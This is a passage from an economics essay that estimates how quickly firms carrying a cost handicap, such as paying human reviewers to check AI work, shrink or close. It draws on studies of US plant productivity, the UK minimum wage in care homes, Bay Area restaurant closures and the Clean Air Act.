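| Mature firms, outside high-tech | just over 5 points (0.14) | just over 5 (0.14) | just under 5 (0.13) |
| Mature firms, high-tech | 6 (0.15) | 5 (0.13) | 3 (0.08) |
| Young firms, outside high-tech | 10 (0.27) | 9 (0.24) | 6 (0.16) |
| Young firms, high-tech | 13 (0.33) | 16 (0.40) | 9 (0.23) |

Young firms react more strongly, perhaps because their owners are still learning how good the business is and expand or give up once they find out. The spread of TFP across plants was flat or rising, so narrower differences between plants did not cause the fall in responsiveness after 2000. Decker and colleagues think that changing size has become harder or more expensive for firms, though they do not identify the obstacle. They also checked whether plants had begun to respond by buying machinery instead of hiring, and found no such shift in high-tech manufacturing. There, a productive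 plant at a young firm invested in equipment at a rate 8 points above the average plant in the 1990s, but only about 3 points above it after 2000. Outside high-tech, investment became more responsive in the 1990s and stayed so, which may explain part of the weaker hiring response there.

### A half-life of about a century

Suppose a plant at a mature firm outside high-tech takes on a handicap of 5 per cent, or 4.9 log points. With a responsiveness of 0.14, its growth gap is

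0.14 × 4.9 ≈ 0.68 percentage points a year

and its half-life is

0.69 / 0.0068 ≈ 101 years

After ten years, the plant would be about 7 per cent smaller than an identical rival without the handicap. For it to halve in five years, responsiveness would have to be about 20 times what Decker and colleagues measured.

Over a decade, luck would matter far more than the handicap. Among the European and US manufacturers that Dosi and colleagues studied, the standard deviation of yearly sales growth ranged from 20 per cent in France to 40 per cent in the UK. If it is 20 per cent and one year's luck does not predict the next, a plant with a 5 per cent handicap has a 47 per cent chance of growing more over ten years than an otherwise identical plant without it. A manager therefore could not detect the handicap by comparing two plants, though an economist who followed thousands could.

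A young firm would lose ground faster, but only for its first five years, after which it no longer counts as young. The highest responsiveness in the table is 0.40, for young high-tech firms in the 1990s. At that rate, a firm with a 5 per cent handicap would lose about 9 per cent of its size relative to its rivals in its first five years. If it then became an ordinary mature firm with a responsiveness of 0.14, it would take another 87 years to shrink to half its original relative size.

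Retail provides a rough check. Decker and colleagues cite research showing that single-shop firms had half of US retail sales and employment in 1977 and a third in 2007. Large national chains, which account for nearly all of the change, were about 30 log points more productive than single-shop firms. Relative to all other retailers combined, single-shop firms therefore halved in size over 30 years, which implies a growth gap of about 2.3 points a year and a responsiveness of about 0.08. This is lower than most of the manufacturing estimates. However, it covers single-shop firms as a group, including new ones that replaced those that closed, so an individual shop probably did worse.

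### Closures

Less productive plants are also more likely to close. Decker and colleagues found this among both young and mature firms, inside and outside high-tech, though the relationship was generally weaker after 2000 than in the 1990s. The growth gap includes closures, so it limits how many extra closures a handicap could cause. Each percentage point added to a plant's yearly chance of closing adds about 2 points to the growth gap, because a closure counts as growth of −200 per cent. If closures accounted for the whole gap of 0.68 points in the example, the handicap would raise the yearly chance of closing by 0.34 percentage points, or about one more closure a year for every 300 plants. By comparison, Dosi and colleagues cite evidence that about half of new firms close within five years, or roughly 13 per cent a year.

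The same arithmetic affects the half-life. When 1 per cent of plants close, employment falls by about 1 per cent, not 2. If the growth gap came entirely from closures, a group of handicapped plants would lose 0.34 per cent of its relative size a year, giving it a half-life of about 200 years. The true half-life should lie between 100 and 200 years if the estimate of responsiveness is right.

The estimate may be too low, partly because economists usually know a plant's revenue but not its prices. A plant that charges 5 per cent more for the same bricks looks 5 per cent more productive, although it makes no more bricks from its clay. In *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2005) studied industries where they could observe prices and quantities separately. Plants that made more from the same inputs charged lower prices, so revenue figures hid part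 of their advantage. Foster and colleagues concluded that earlier research had understated how much both efficiency and strong demand help a plant survive.

Costly oversight could hide a firm's disadvantage in the same way. If a firm passes the whole cost of its reviewers on to customers, its revenue per dollar of inputs matches its rivals', so it looks equally productive even as the higher price drives buyers away. Growth would then respond more to the true handicap than to the measured one. But a firm whose buyers want a person to check the work can outlive cheaper rivals even if it is inefficient.

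### The estimate in the published version

In *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity*, the journal version of the study, Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2020) again found that differences in productivity had widened while firms' responses had weakened. However, they now preferred a different measure of productivity, which uses each input's share of revenue instead of its share of cost and combines a plant's efficiency with demand for its products.

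In the *Online Appendix for "Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity"*, Decker and colleagues report a responsiveness on this measure of 0.31 for mature firms and 0.44 for young ones at the start of the period. These figures fall by 0.002 and 0.004 a year, and would reach about 0.25 and 0.31 after thirty years. The estimates for mature firms are roughly twice the 0.14 derived from the working paper.

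Converting a cost handicap to the new scale removes most of the difference. In the model that accompanies the estimates, a firm has to cut its price to sell more, so a 1 per cent rise in output raises revenue by only φ per cent. Decker and colleagues set φ at 0.67 when they calibrate the model. A 4.9-point loss of efficiency therefore lowers the new measure by 0.67 × 4.9 = 3.3 log points. With a responsiveness of 0.31, the growth gap is about 1 point a year and the half-life about 70 years. With 0.25, the half-life is about 85 years. The published estimates thus give a half-life somewhat shorter than a century, but a 5 per cent handicap would still be far from eliminating a firm within a decade.

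### Fading gaps and measurement error

An oversight cost would last longer than most of the productivity gaps in these data. If a plant is 40 log points ahead of its industry this year and keeps 65 per cent of its lead each year, it will be 26 points ahead next year and 17 the year after. Its managers have little reason to build a larger factory for an advantage that is likely to vanish, and the managers of a plant that has fallen behind may wait for things to improve. A firm that intends to keep its reviewers for good can't expect its disadvantage to fade. Decker and colleagues note that firms should respond more strongly to longer-lasting gaps when changing size is costly. Responsiveness to a permanent handicap could therefore be well above 0.14.

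Measurement error also makes the estimated responsiveness too low. If a survey misstates a plant's materials or machinery, the plant appears more or less productive than it is, but the error doesn't affect its growth. If random errors made up a quarter of the variance in measured TFP, true responsiveness would be 0.14 / 0.75 = 0.19 and the half-life in the example would be about 76 years. If they made up half, the half-life would be about 50 years.

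Errors in counting employees can have the opposite effect. If a firm reports too few workers in one year, its revenue per worker looks too high, and it appears to grow when the next year's count is right. In manufacturing, Decker and colleagues avoided this problem by using separate sources of employment data to calculate productivity and growth. They also added random errors to the headcounts in a simulated economy and found that responsiveness changed little, but this simulation did not include errors in measuring materials or machinery.

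Evidence from the wider economy casts doubt on the idea that firms respond more strongly to lasting productivity gaps than to passing ones. In an appendix, Decker and colleagues estimate responsiveness for firms across the private economy, using revenue per worker because TFP is not available. The estimate for mature firms is 0.26. It falls to 0.11 when they use only the part of each firm's productivity that could be predicted from the previous year's, which removes one-year errors and leaves roughly the lasting part of the gap. Some of the fall presumably comes from removing errors in the count of workers. But if firms reacted much more strongly to lasting gaps, one would expect the estimate to rise.

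These figures are easiest to apply to a firm whose costs are almost entirely staff, such as a small software contractor. If it hires 5 per cent more people to review the same output, its revenue per worker falls by 4.9 log points. The half-life is 55 years with a responsiveness of 0.26 and 130 years with 0.11. Lenders and insurers may be different. Decker and colleagues left finance, insurance and property out of the working paper because output in those industries is hard to measure.

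These estimates all measure jobs, but the argument about oversight is about customers and control of the market. The difference matters little when a firm's handicap is constant, because a firm that always needs 5 per cent more staff per unit will lose staff and sales at the same rate. It matters more when a firm replaces workers with machines, because its employment can fall even if its sales don't.

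### Whether the shrinking stops

The century-long half-life assumes that a handicapped plant keeps losing ground at the same rate for as long as the handicap lasts. Decker and colleagues compared plants of similar size, so their results show how a plant of a given size responds to low productivity, but not whether a plant that has already shrunk will keep shrinking.

In the simplest version of their model, where changing size costs nothing, the logarithm of employment grows by

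growth = a / (1 − φ) − e

where *a* is the logarithm of productivity on the new scale and *e* is the logarithm of employment in the previous year, both relative to the industry. A firm whose productivity drops gets smaller until *e* equals a/(1 − φ), and its growth then returns to normal. With φ = 0.67, a permanent 5 per cent handicap costs the firm about 10 log points of employment, or 9 per cent, and no more. When changing size is costly, the adjustment takes longer. At 0.68 points a year, the firm would need about 14 years to lose that much, and after that the half-life would never arrive. This is the model in which a firm loses share once, with a σ of 3.

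The sales data that Dosi and colleagues used also favour that model, and they imply an even smaller loss. A firm's sales grew about 0.2 percentage points faster for each log point of extra productivity in the same year, and about 0.2 points slower for each log point of extra productivity in the year before. If a firm's handicap stays constant, the two effects cancel out after the first year. A firm that spends nearly all its money on staff and adds 5 per cent more of them would lose about 1 per cent of its sales in the first year and no more after that.

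A loss of 1 per cent seems too small, even if customers are slow to switch. Dosi and colleagues suggest that this is because an industry such as car-making consists of several smaller markets. A Fiat 500 does not compete with a Ferrari, so we can't use Ferrari's higher value added per worker to predict whether Fiat will lose customers. A comparison across the whole industry therefore hides competition between close rivals. If this is right, two firms that process identical insurance claims could take business from each other much faster than the industry-wide estimates imply. Dosi and colleagues did not have the product-level data to test this explanation.

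### How much of productivity growth comes from selection

Dosi and colleagues also found that, in the median industry, productivity explained 19 per cent of the variation in firms' sales growth in France, 18 per cent in Germany, 15 per cent in the United States and 14 per cent in the UK. Lasting firm characteristics unrelated to measured productivity explained more. Productivity alone is therefore a poor guide to which firms will expand, but the low percentages don't show that selection is slow. A handicap could reduce every firm's growth by 5 points a year and still explain little of the variation if growth varied by 40 points. Dosi and colleagues expected omitted influences, such as research spending, to make productivity look more important than it is.

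They then divided each industry's productivity growth into the part that came from firms becoming more productive and the part that came from workers moving to more productive firms. The second part, which reflects selection, accounted for a median of 10 per cent of growth in France, 9 per cent in the United States, 6 per cent in the UK and −1 per cent in Germany, where workers in the median industry moved slightly towards less productive firms. The United States and the UK did not stand out, despite their reputation for freer markets. Selection did seem stronger among firms with fewer than 250 employees, especially in those two countries.

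These percentages leave out firms that opened or closed, because the company accounts didn't distinguish a closure from missing data. They also cover only 2000 to 2007, when responsiveness among US manufacturers was already falling. Decker and colleagues give selection more weight, calculating that weaker responsiveness was reducing productivity growth in US high-tech manufacturing by as much as 2 log points a year by 2010. They warned, however, that their method is least reliable at the end of the period. Even a slow movement of workers towards better plants can add up when plants differ in productivity by 40 log points. A 2 per cent oversight cost creates a much smaller difference, so selection would have much less effect. If such a cost disappeared from an industry within a few years, the more likely cause would be firms dismissing their reviewers, since within-firm change accounts for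 about nine-tenths or more of the productivity growth that Dosi and colleagues measured.

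## British care homes: when a cost exceeds the margin

On the US estimates, a factory with a 5 per cent handicap would take most of a century to halve in size, assuming it can pay its bills in the meantime. A firm whose extra costs exceed its profit may close while most of its customers are still happy with it.

### The handicap that removes all profit

Suppose a firm has revenue of 1 and an operating margin (operating profit as a share of revenue) of *m*, so its costs are 1 − m. A handicap of *h* adds (1 − m)h to those costs. The firm recovers a share *r* of the increase, its pass-through, by raising its price. If it still sells as much as before, its profit is

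profit = m − (1 − r)(1 − m)h

which reaches zero at

h = m / ((1 − m)(1 − r))

For a firm with a margin of 8 per cent, this threshold is 8.7 per cent if the firm can't raise its price and 17 per cent if it recovers half the cost. Below the threshold the owner earns less. With a 5 per cent handicap and no price increase, the same firm keeps a margin of 3.4 per cent, so the owner has no reason to close.

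Testing this requires an industry where costs jump and firms can't raise prices to match. British care homes came close to that in April 1999, when the UK introduced a national minimum wage of £3.60 an hour for adults.

### The minimum wage of 1999

*Minimum Wages and Firm Profitability* (Draca, Machin and Van Reenen, 2008) uses surveys of care homes from just before and just after the new minimum wage took effect. Most homes were small businesses with 15 to 20 staff and no union. The average wage was £3.98 an hour, and 32 per cent of staff earned less than the new minimum. The government paid for 53 per cent of residents at a capped price and did not raise the cap when wages went up.

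Some homes already paid everyone more than £3.60, while others had to raise the pay of most of their staff. Draca and colleagues measured this with a wage gap, the percentage by which a home's wage bill had to rise to bring every worker up to the minimum. The gap averaged 3.7 per cent. A home with a gap of 10 per cent raised its average wage by 8.9 per cent more than a home with no gap. To check whether low-paying homes were catching up anyway, they repeated the comparison for 1992–93 with an imaginary minimum at the same point in the pay distribution. A 10 per cent gap then predicted an extra rise of only 2.4 per cent.

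The minimum wage substantially reduced profits. A gap of 10 per cent reduced a home's margin by 4.9 percentage points, so a home with the average gap lost 1.8 points of an average margin of 11.9. Wages were 39.8 per cent of revenue, so a 3.7 per cent rise in the wage bill should reduce the margin by 1.5 points if the home changes neither staffing nor prices. The estimated loss is close to that, which suggests that homes absorbed the whole cost. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for a 10 per cent gap is wide, from about 1 to 9 points, and at the lower end homes would have passed on about three-quarters of the cost. Comparing homes with each other also can't reveal a price rise that every home made, and the average margin rose during the year from 11.9 to 12.6 per cent.

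*Where the minimum wage bites hard* (Machin, Manning and Rahman, 2003), the first study of these homes, found that the minimum wage very strongly compressed wages at the bottom. Homes cut employment and hours somewhat, but not by much considering how much wages had changed.

The minimum wage raised the average home's total costs by about 1.7 per cent. With a profit margin of 11.9 per cent and no pass-through to prices, costs would have had to rise by 13.5 per cent to remove the home's profit, which would have required a 30 per cent rise in its wage bill. The cost of the new wage exceeded the margin only in homes that were already close to breaking even or that paid far lower wages than the others.

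### Whether the homes closed

Closures were common in any case. Of the homes on the South Coast of England that Draca and colleagues could follow, 22.6 per cent closed between 1998 and August 2001, or roughly 8 per cent a year. Homes with larger wage gaps were slightly more likely to close, but the difference was not statistically significant. The coefficient in the working paper's table puts the effect of the average gap at 1.5 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −1.3 to 4.2 points. The paper's text gives 0.1 points, which appears to be a slip. Machin and Wilson (2004), in *Minimum wages in a low-wage labour market*, also found no detectable effect on closures between 1999 and 2001. Draca and colleagues modelled their test on this earlier one, so the two results together provide little more evidence than one alone.

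A null result is weak evidence here because even a strict version of the threshold predicts a small effect. Suppose margins were normally distributed around 11.9 per cent with a standard deviation of 10 points. About 12 per cent of homes would already have been losing money before 1999, and taking 1.5 points off every margin would raise that to 15 per cent. If all the newly loss-making homes closed within three years, closures would rise by 3 points, which lies inside the confidence interval. We can't tell from the data whether the threshold works as the formula predicts or whether owners put up with losses.

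According to *Care home closures in England*, closures rose substantially between 1998 and 2000 and then seem to have continued at about 5 per cent a year, with smaller homes losing the most capacity. Regulators and owners blamed local authorities, which bought most places and were under pressure to hold fees down, and national policies that raised costs, including the minimum wage. They could be right even though the statistical tests found nothing. Low fees squeezed high-paying and low-paying homes alike, so comparing the two would not show the effect.

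Draca and colleagues ran a second test on the accounts of companies in many industries. They compared firms where average pay was below £12,000 a year with firms where it was between £12,000 and £20,000. After the minimum wage came in, gross margins fell by 2.1 points in the first group and rose by 0.6 in the second. With other influences held constant, the difference between the two changes was 3.1 points, or 7.7 per cent of the low-wage firms' original margin. Again, low-wage firms did not become more likely to close.

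Profit margins fell by 4.2 points in less competitive industries and by a statistically insignificant 1.0 points in the others. *Minimum wages and firm profitability* (Draca, Machin and Van Reenen, 2011), the journal version, also reports larger falls where firms had more market power. Firms in competitive industries have little profit to give up, so they presumably all raised their prices, which would have been possible because the law applied to all of them.

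### The National Living Wage of 2016

In April 2016 the government raised the minimum hourly wage for workers aged 25 and over from £6.70 to £7.20 and called the new rate the National Living Wage. Giupponi and Machin (2018), in *Changing the Structure of Minimum Wages*, tracked 4,134 English care homes over the next year. Just before the change, 51 per cent of staff earned less than the new legal minimum for their age, and bringing them up to it required an average increase of 4 per cent in a home's wage bill. Labour made up about 60 per cent of costs, so total costs had to rise by about 2.4 per cent.

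Care homes could not raise prices any more easily than in 1999. Local authorities funded 60 per cent of places in 2014, and the fees they paid had fallen by about 5 per cent in real terms since 2010. In a survey of care homes, Giupponi and Machin found no significant evidence that the most affected homes raised their fees more than the others. Employment fell by perhaps 1 or 2 per cent, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out no change. Only 1.9 per cent of homes closed within the year, and homes with a larger wage gap were no more likely to close.

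The quality of care fell. The Care Quality Commission, England's care regulator, grades homes on a four-point scale from "inadequate" to "outstanding". Giupponi and Machin estimate that a 4 per cent rise in average pay lowered a home's rating by about 0.1 of a grade, equivalent to one home in ten dropping a grade. Ratings also fell on each of the five questions that inspectors ask, such as whether the home is safe and well run. Inspectors returned more often to homes with poor ratings, which could distort the comparison, so the estimates hold the initial rating constant. Hours of work per resident barely changed, so homes presumably saved on something else, perhaps training, food or repairs.

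A firm that pays for human oversight could do the same by keeping its reviewers but giving each of them less time per item. The cost per item would fall, and the reviews would catch fewer problems. Someone who counted only closures or job losses would miss this decline in oversight.

Many care homes also gave workers under 25 the new adult rate of £7.20, though the law allowed them to keep paying £6.70. Among care assistants under 25 whose pay records had been updated since April 2016, 35 per cent earned exactly £7.20 a year later. Giupponi and Machin calculate that paying every care assistant only the legal minimum for their age would have saved homes up to 1.7 per cent of their total costs. They think employers wanted to treat people doing the same job alike. In their survey, none of the managers who commented on the new wage mentioned the trouble of running two pay scales. Managers under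 pressure kept this voluntary cost for at least a year, though many of their competitors had it too.

A cost shock can also reduce the need for supervision. Georgiadis's *Efficiency Wages and the Economic Effects of the Minimum Wage* studied care homes after 1999 and found support for the idea that better-paid staff need less supervision because they have more to lose if caught slacking. Ruffini's *Worker earnings, service quality, and firm profitability* (2020) found that higher minimum wages improved care in US nursing homes and that firms offset the extra labour cost. So the fall in quality in England was not inevitable, and may have depended on how little homes could charge.

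### Restaurants around San Francisco

Restaurants set their own prices, and their customers rate them in public. The San Francisco Bay Area was a good place to look for closures because it had 21 local minimum-wage increases within a few years, the economist Michael Luca explains in *How Yelp can help with policy analyses* (Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research). *Survival of the Fittest* (Luca and Luca, 2019) compared the effects on restaurants with different ratings on Yelp, a review site. A one-dollar increase made a restaurant with the median rating of 3.5 stars 10 per cent more likely to close, but had no discernible effect on a five-star restaurant.

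The 10 per cent is a relative increase, so if 10 in 100 such restaurants would have closed anyway, 11 close. Lower-rated restaurants were already closer to closing, as expected from the threshold if diners' ratings are a rough guide to margins. They also raised their prices, but some still closed.

The contrast between restaurants and care homes is smaller than it first appears. If staff on the minimum wage account for a quarter of a restaurant's costs, raising the minimum from $12 to $13 increases its costs by about 2 per cent, close to the 1.7 per cent in care homes. The care home estimate of 1.5 extra closures on a base of 22.6 is a relative increase of 6 per cent. Luca and Luca found a slightly larger effect and could separate weaker firms from stronger ones. A study that averages over both can easily miss closures among the weaker firms.

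### Why an uneven cost is harder to pass on

A minimum wage applies to every restaurant in a city, but only some competitors may bear the cost of oversight. *International Shocks, Variable Markups, and Domestic Prices* (Amiti, Itskhoki and Konings, 2019) measured how manufacturers in Belgium set prices. A typical firm raised its price by 0.6 per cent when its own costs rose by 1 per cent, and by 0.4 per cent when its competitors' prices rose by 1 per cent, even if its own costs hadn't changed.

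Suppose every firm's costs rise by 10 per cent. Each firm raises its price by 6 per cent in response to its own costs. Its competitors do the same, so it adds 40 per cent of their increase, or 2.4 per cent, then another 0.96 per cent, and so on. The increases add up to 10 per cent, so prices rise in proportion to costs. If only one firm's costs rise, it raises its price by only about 6 per cent, because its competitors have little reason to raise theirs.

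Pass-through also depends on firm size. Amiti and colleagues found that small firms passed on their whole cost increase and ignored competitors' prices, while large firms gave their own costs and competitors' prices a weight of about 0.5 each. In *Energy Cost Pass-Through in US Manufacturing*, Ganapati, Shapiro and Walker (2020) found that US producers of goods such as cement and bread passed on about 70 per cent of changes in their energy costs. Energy prices tend to affect neighbouring plants at the same time, so this was largely a shared cost. At an 8 per cent margin, a pass-through of 70 per cent gives a threshold of 29 per cent.

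But the formula assumes that sales stay the same. That is reasonable when every firm bears the cost, but a firm that raises its price alone loses customers. The model of differentiated products gives the size of this effect. With σ = 5, the firm spends 80 per cent of its revenue on costs that vary with output. If its margin is 8 per cent, the remaining 12 per cent goes on fixed costs. The firm then takes on a 5 per cent handicap in the form of an extra cost per unit, such as a reviewer's time. The second column gives its resulting profit as a share of its original revenue.

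| What the firm does with its price | Profit after the handicap |
|---|---|
| Leaves it unchanged | 3.4% |
| Raises it to recover half the cost per unit | 3.8% |
| Raises it to the most profitable level | 4.0% |

Raising the price hardly helps, because the lost sales almost exactly offset the higher margin on each sale. Even at the best price, this firm's profit reaches zero at a handicap of about 12 per cent, well below the 17 per cent that the formula gives for half pass-through. For a firm that bears a cost its competitors don't, the threshold with no pass-through is therefore a better guide than the pass-through studies suggest.

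### Margins in other industries

Large companies' accounts give a rough idea of margins elsewhere. In their 2024 financial years, operating margins were about 4 per cent at Walmart and about 6 per cent at Concentrix, which runs customer service for other companies. They were about 15 per cent at Accenture, which sells consulting and software work, and about 45 per cent at Microsoft. The table compares the resulting thresholds with the oversight handicaps estimated earlier for similar work.

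| Type of firm | Margin | Threshold, no pass-through | Threshold, half pass-through | Estimated oversight handicap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large retailer | 4% | 4.2% | 8.3% | 0.4–1.2% |
| Customer service contractor | 6% | 6.4% | 13% | 12–40% |
| Care home, 1998 | 11.9% | 13.5% | 27% | – |
| Contract software developer | 15% | 18% | 35% | 6–12% |
| Large software product company | 45% | 82% | 164% | 2–4% |

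Customer service contractors are in the most danger. They earn little on each dollar of sales, and supervision would be a large part of their costs, so a contractor that kept it while its competitors did not would probably lose money immediately. Retailers have even thinner margins, but customer service is such a small part of their costs that they could easily afford to have people check the work. A software product company could pay for full human review many times over.

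Microsoft and Accenture are more profitable than most of their competitors. A small contract developer with a margin of 5 per cent has a threshold of 5.3 per cent, below the lowest estimate of its handicap. Many young software companies make no profit, and the formula gives them a threshold below zero. They already depend on investors' money, so their survival depends on whether those investors will pay for reviewers as well.

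### Why loss-making firms stay open

A firm that has passed its threshold doesn't necessarily close. A care home with revenue of £1 million might spend £800,000 on wages, food and energy and need £120,000 a year to cover wear on its building and equipment, leaving a profit of £80,000. A handicap of 12 per cent adds about £110,000 to its costs and turns that profit into a loss of about £30,000.

The home does not have to pay for wear and tear every year, however. It still takes in £90,000 more than it pays out, which the owner would lose by closing. Unless the building is worth more as something else, the owner does best to keep the home open until the roof or the boilers need replacing, and close it then. Closing immediately makes sense only if the home's income no longer covers wages, food and energy, which would take a handicap of 22 per cent.

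For handicaps between 8.7 and 22 per cent, the speed of closure depends on how long the equipment lasts. If it lasts ten years and its age is spread evenly across firms, a tenth of the firms have to decide each year whether to replace it, and half will have closed after five years. With buildings that last 30 years, half will have closed after 15 years.

Debt can bring closure forward. If the home owes its bank £100,000 a year, it is £10,000 short each year, and savings of £30,000 will cover that for three years. The bank then has to choose between accepting smaller payments and selling the building. It may well accept smaller payments if nobody else wants a care home, but it may sell quickly if the building would make good flats.

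New firms react sooner, because someone deciding whether to build a care home has to expect to earn back the whole £120,000 a year. A handicap of 9 per cent is enough to put them off, while existing homes carry on. Draca and colleagues found some signs of this after 1999. Once they allowed for earlier trends, the rate at which new firms entered low-wage industries fell by 3.6 percentage points, from a base of 9.3 per cent, and the exit rate rose by 1.5 points. Neither change was statistically significant. But if entry did fall that much, low-wage firms could become scarcer over the years without an unusual number of closures.

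Firms that use AI for office work tend to own little equipment. They rent offices and computing power, and their largest cost is often staff. They stop paying for all of these soon after they close, so the gap between the two thresholds is narrow and they have less reason to continue at a loss. A customer service contractor with a 6 per cent margin would lose 13 per cent of its revenue a year if its costs rose by 20 per cent and it couldn't pass the increase on to customers. With cash and credit equal to a tenth of a year's revenue, it would run out of money in about nine months.

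## Factories under the Clean Air Act

The minimum wage applied to every British care home, though it cost some more than others. From the 1970s, the Clean Air Act imposed much more uneven costs on US factories. A paper mill in a county with dirty air had to buy pollution-control equipment and obtain permits that an identical mill in a cleaner county did not need, even if both sold to the same customers. Economists have used this difference to measure what happens to producers who bear a cost that their rivals do not.

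### Which plants faced the stricter rules

After Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1970, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set national limits for four pollutants: carbon monoxide, ozone, sulphur dioxide and airborne particles. For each pollutant, the EPA classes a county as "attainment" if its air meets the limit and "nonattainment" if it doesn't. In a nonattainment county, a polluter that wanted to build or expand had to reach the lowest achievable emission rate regardless of cost. From 1977 it also had to offset its new emissions with a larger cut elsewhere in the county. States set emission limits for existing plants in these counties and inspected those plants more often.

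In attainment counties, firms building large new plants negotiated the required equipment with regulators case by case, and regulators took the expense into account. Existing plants and small investments there were essentially unregulated. Plants that did not emit the pollutant were exempt from the rules in all counties.

Greenstone (2002), in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity*, matched the designations of 3,070 counties to 1.75 million plant records from the manufacturing censuses of 1967 to 1987. He could compare a steelworks in a nonattainment county with steelworks elsewhere, which removes the effect of foreign competition on the whole industry. He could also compare it with cleaner factories in the same county. Without that comparison, the effects of the 1980–82 recession in Pittsburgh would look like effects of regulation, because the area failed all four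 standards at the time. A third comparison was between the plant's growth in years when its county failed a standard and its growth in other years. This was possible because designations changed often. Only 21 of the 945 counties that failed at least one standard kept the same designations throughout.

Some counties exceeded the ozone limit because of the weather. Wind carried ozone from the Ohio Valley to the Northeast, putting even counties that produced little of their own over the limit. Some plants therefore faced the stricter rules for reasons unrelated to how well local industry was doing.

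### Jobs, capital and output

The table shows Greenstone's preferred estimates of how much the rules reduced growth over five years at plants that emitted the pollutant in question.

| Pollutant | Jobs | Capital | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon monoxide | −16.3% | −9.2% | −14.6% |
| Ozone | −4.9% | −4.1% | −3.2% |
| Sulphur dioxide | +0.1% | −6.3% | −1.0% |
| Particles | −2.4% | −4.3% | −3.2% |

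Only the carbon monoxide effects on jobs and output and the ozone effect on jobs are statistically significant. The estimates imply that from 1972 to 1987, nonattainment counties lost about 590,000 jobs (3.4 per cent of manufacturing employment), $37 billion of capital and $75 billion of output relative to attainment counties, in 1987 dollars. The 95 per cent confidence interval for jobs runs from 118,000 to 1.07 million, and the intervals for capital and output include zero.

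The total also depends on whether one compares each plant with itself over time. When Greenstone left out that comparison, the effect on jobs fell to 8.6 per cent for carbon monoxide and 1.1 per cent for ozone. Applied to the same workforce, those estimates imply about 197,000 lost jobs, a third of the headline figure. Greenstone prefers the larger estimate because dirty counties may offer polluters advantages, such as good roads or suitable workers, that mask the job losses. However, a statistical test did not show that the plant-by-plant adjustments improved the model, so the smaller estimate deserves some weight.

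He also checked the popular idea that regulated plants take on engineers and compliance officers while cutting production workers, and found that regulation affected the two groups about equally. Fast growth pollutes the air, so a county might fail the standard just before its growth would have slowed anyway, which could make regulation look more harmful than it was. Adjusting for earlier growth changed the estimates little.

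### The loss of productivity

Greenstone, List and Syverson (2012), in *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing*, measured the cost itself, using nearly 1.2 million yearly observations of plants from 1972 to 1993. Their model treats compliance as labour and machinery that the plant pays for but that make no product:

TFP = A × λ_L^α × λ_K^(1−α)

Here *A* is the plant's technology, α is labour's share of costs, and λ_L and λ_K are the fractions of its labour and capital used to make the product. If labour accounts for half of costs and one worker in ten works only on compliance, TFP falls to 0.9^0.5, or about 95 per cent, of its former level. Human reviewers would count in the formula the same way as compliance workers.

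Among plants that stayed open, the rules lowered TFP by 2.6 per cent. Other versions of the comparison gave losses between 1.6 and 4.4 per cent. Greenstone and colleagues then corrected the 2.6 per cent estimate for two problems.

First, the data recorded revenue, so price rises hid part of the productivity loss. Across 459 industries, prices rose by about 0.35 per cent for every 1 per cent fall in total factor productivity (TFP). A true TFP loss of 4.0 per cent would therefore appear as 2.6 per cent when measured by revenue.

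The second is that the plants with the largest losses may have closed and so be missing from the data. Greenstone and colleagues assumed that every plant that closed had suffered a worse-than-median change in productivity. If 6 per cent of a group closes, the group's median change equals the change at the 44th percentile of the survivors. The correction is the gap between that and the survivors' median, which came to between 0.7 and 0.8 points and brings the loss to 4.8 per cent. Applying the price correction to this part as well would give about 5.1 per cent. They put the annual cost at $21 billion in 2010 dollars, or 8.8 per cent of manufacturing profits.

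Ready-mixed concrete is the only industry in which the study compared regulated plants' prices directly. Concrete plants in nonattainment counties charged 2.7 per cent more and made 3.3 per cent less concrete from the same inputs, although the second figure is not statistically significant. The plants seem to have recovered about four-fifths of the cost through higher prices. Concrete is expensive to transport, so a plant's competitors are mostly nearby and under the same rules, which would explain why plants could pass on so much of the cost. Makers of organic chemicals, which are cheaper to ship, lost 17 per cent of their TFP as measured by revenue.

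### The handicap and the growth gap

A 4.8 per cent loss of TFP raises cost per unit by about 5 per cent, so the average regulated plant had the same cost disadvantage as in the earlier examples.

Dividing Greenstone's 590,000 lost jobs by the total jobs covered by the rules in his three five-year periods gives a loss of 4.8 per cent per period, or a growth gap of about 1 percentage point a year. That total counts a plant's jobs twice if the plant emitted two regulated pollutants. Counting each plant once would raise the gap to at most 1.4 points a year.

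| Plants | Jobs lost in five years | Growth gap, points a year | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, each plant compared with itself | 4.8% | 1.0 | 72 years |
| Average, without that comparison | 1.6% | 0.3 | 215 years |
| Carbon monoxide emitters | 16.3% | 3.3 | 21 years |
| Paper mills in counties that failed all four standards | 29% | 5.8 | 12 years |

The average gap of 1 point implies a responsiveness of about 0.2, and the full range of 0.3 to 1.4 points implies 0.07 to 0.29. The estimate from ordinary differences between US plants, 0.14, falls within the implied range. So a regulatory handicap that owners could see coming does not seem to have shrunk plants at a very different speed from other handicaps.

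This agreement does not hold for individual pollutants. Carbon monoxide rules removed the largest share of jobs at the plants they covered, yet they appeared to raise TFP by 1.7 per cent. The gain came from oil refineries; without them the effect was close to zero. Steelworks and other carbon monoxide emitters therefore lost a large share of their jobs without a measurable rise in costs. Permits and offsets may have stopped them from expanding, whatever their costs were. If so, the average growth gap includes losses that a 5 per cent cost handicap alone would not have caused. A firm that turns down orders because nobody can check the work would be limited in a similar way.

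### Closures, shrinkage and new plants elsewhere

Greenstone and colleagues estimate that regulated plants were about 0.4 percentage points more likely to close each year, compared with an average closure rate of 3.7 per cent. Closures can therefore explain at most two-fifths of a 1-point gap in annual growth. Plants that stayed open also shrank. Applying Greenstone's estimates for these plants to the regulated workforce gives a loss of 2 per cent over five years, or 0.4 points a year. That leaves roughly a fifth of the gap for new plants that opened elsewhere, though the split is rough because the figures come from different samples. On the smaller estimate of job losses, shrinkage at plants that stayed open explains the whole decline.

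Counts of new plants suggest that regulation strongly affected where firms built. Becker and Henderson, in *Effects of air quality regulations on polluting industries* (2000), found that nonattainment status reduced openings in polluting industries by 26 to 45 per cent. Openings fell most in industries with big plants, because regulators pursued large polluters harder than small ones.

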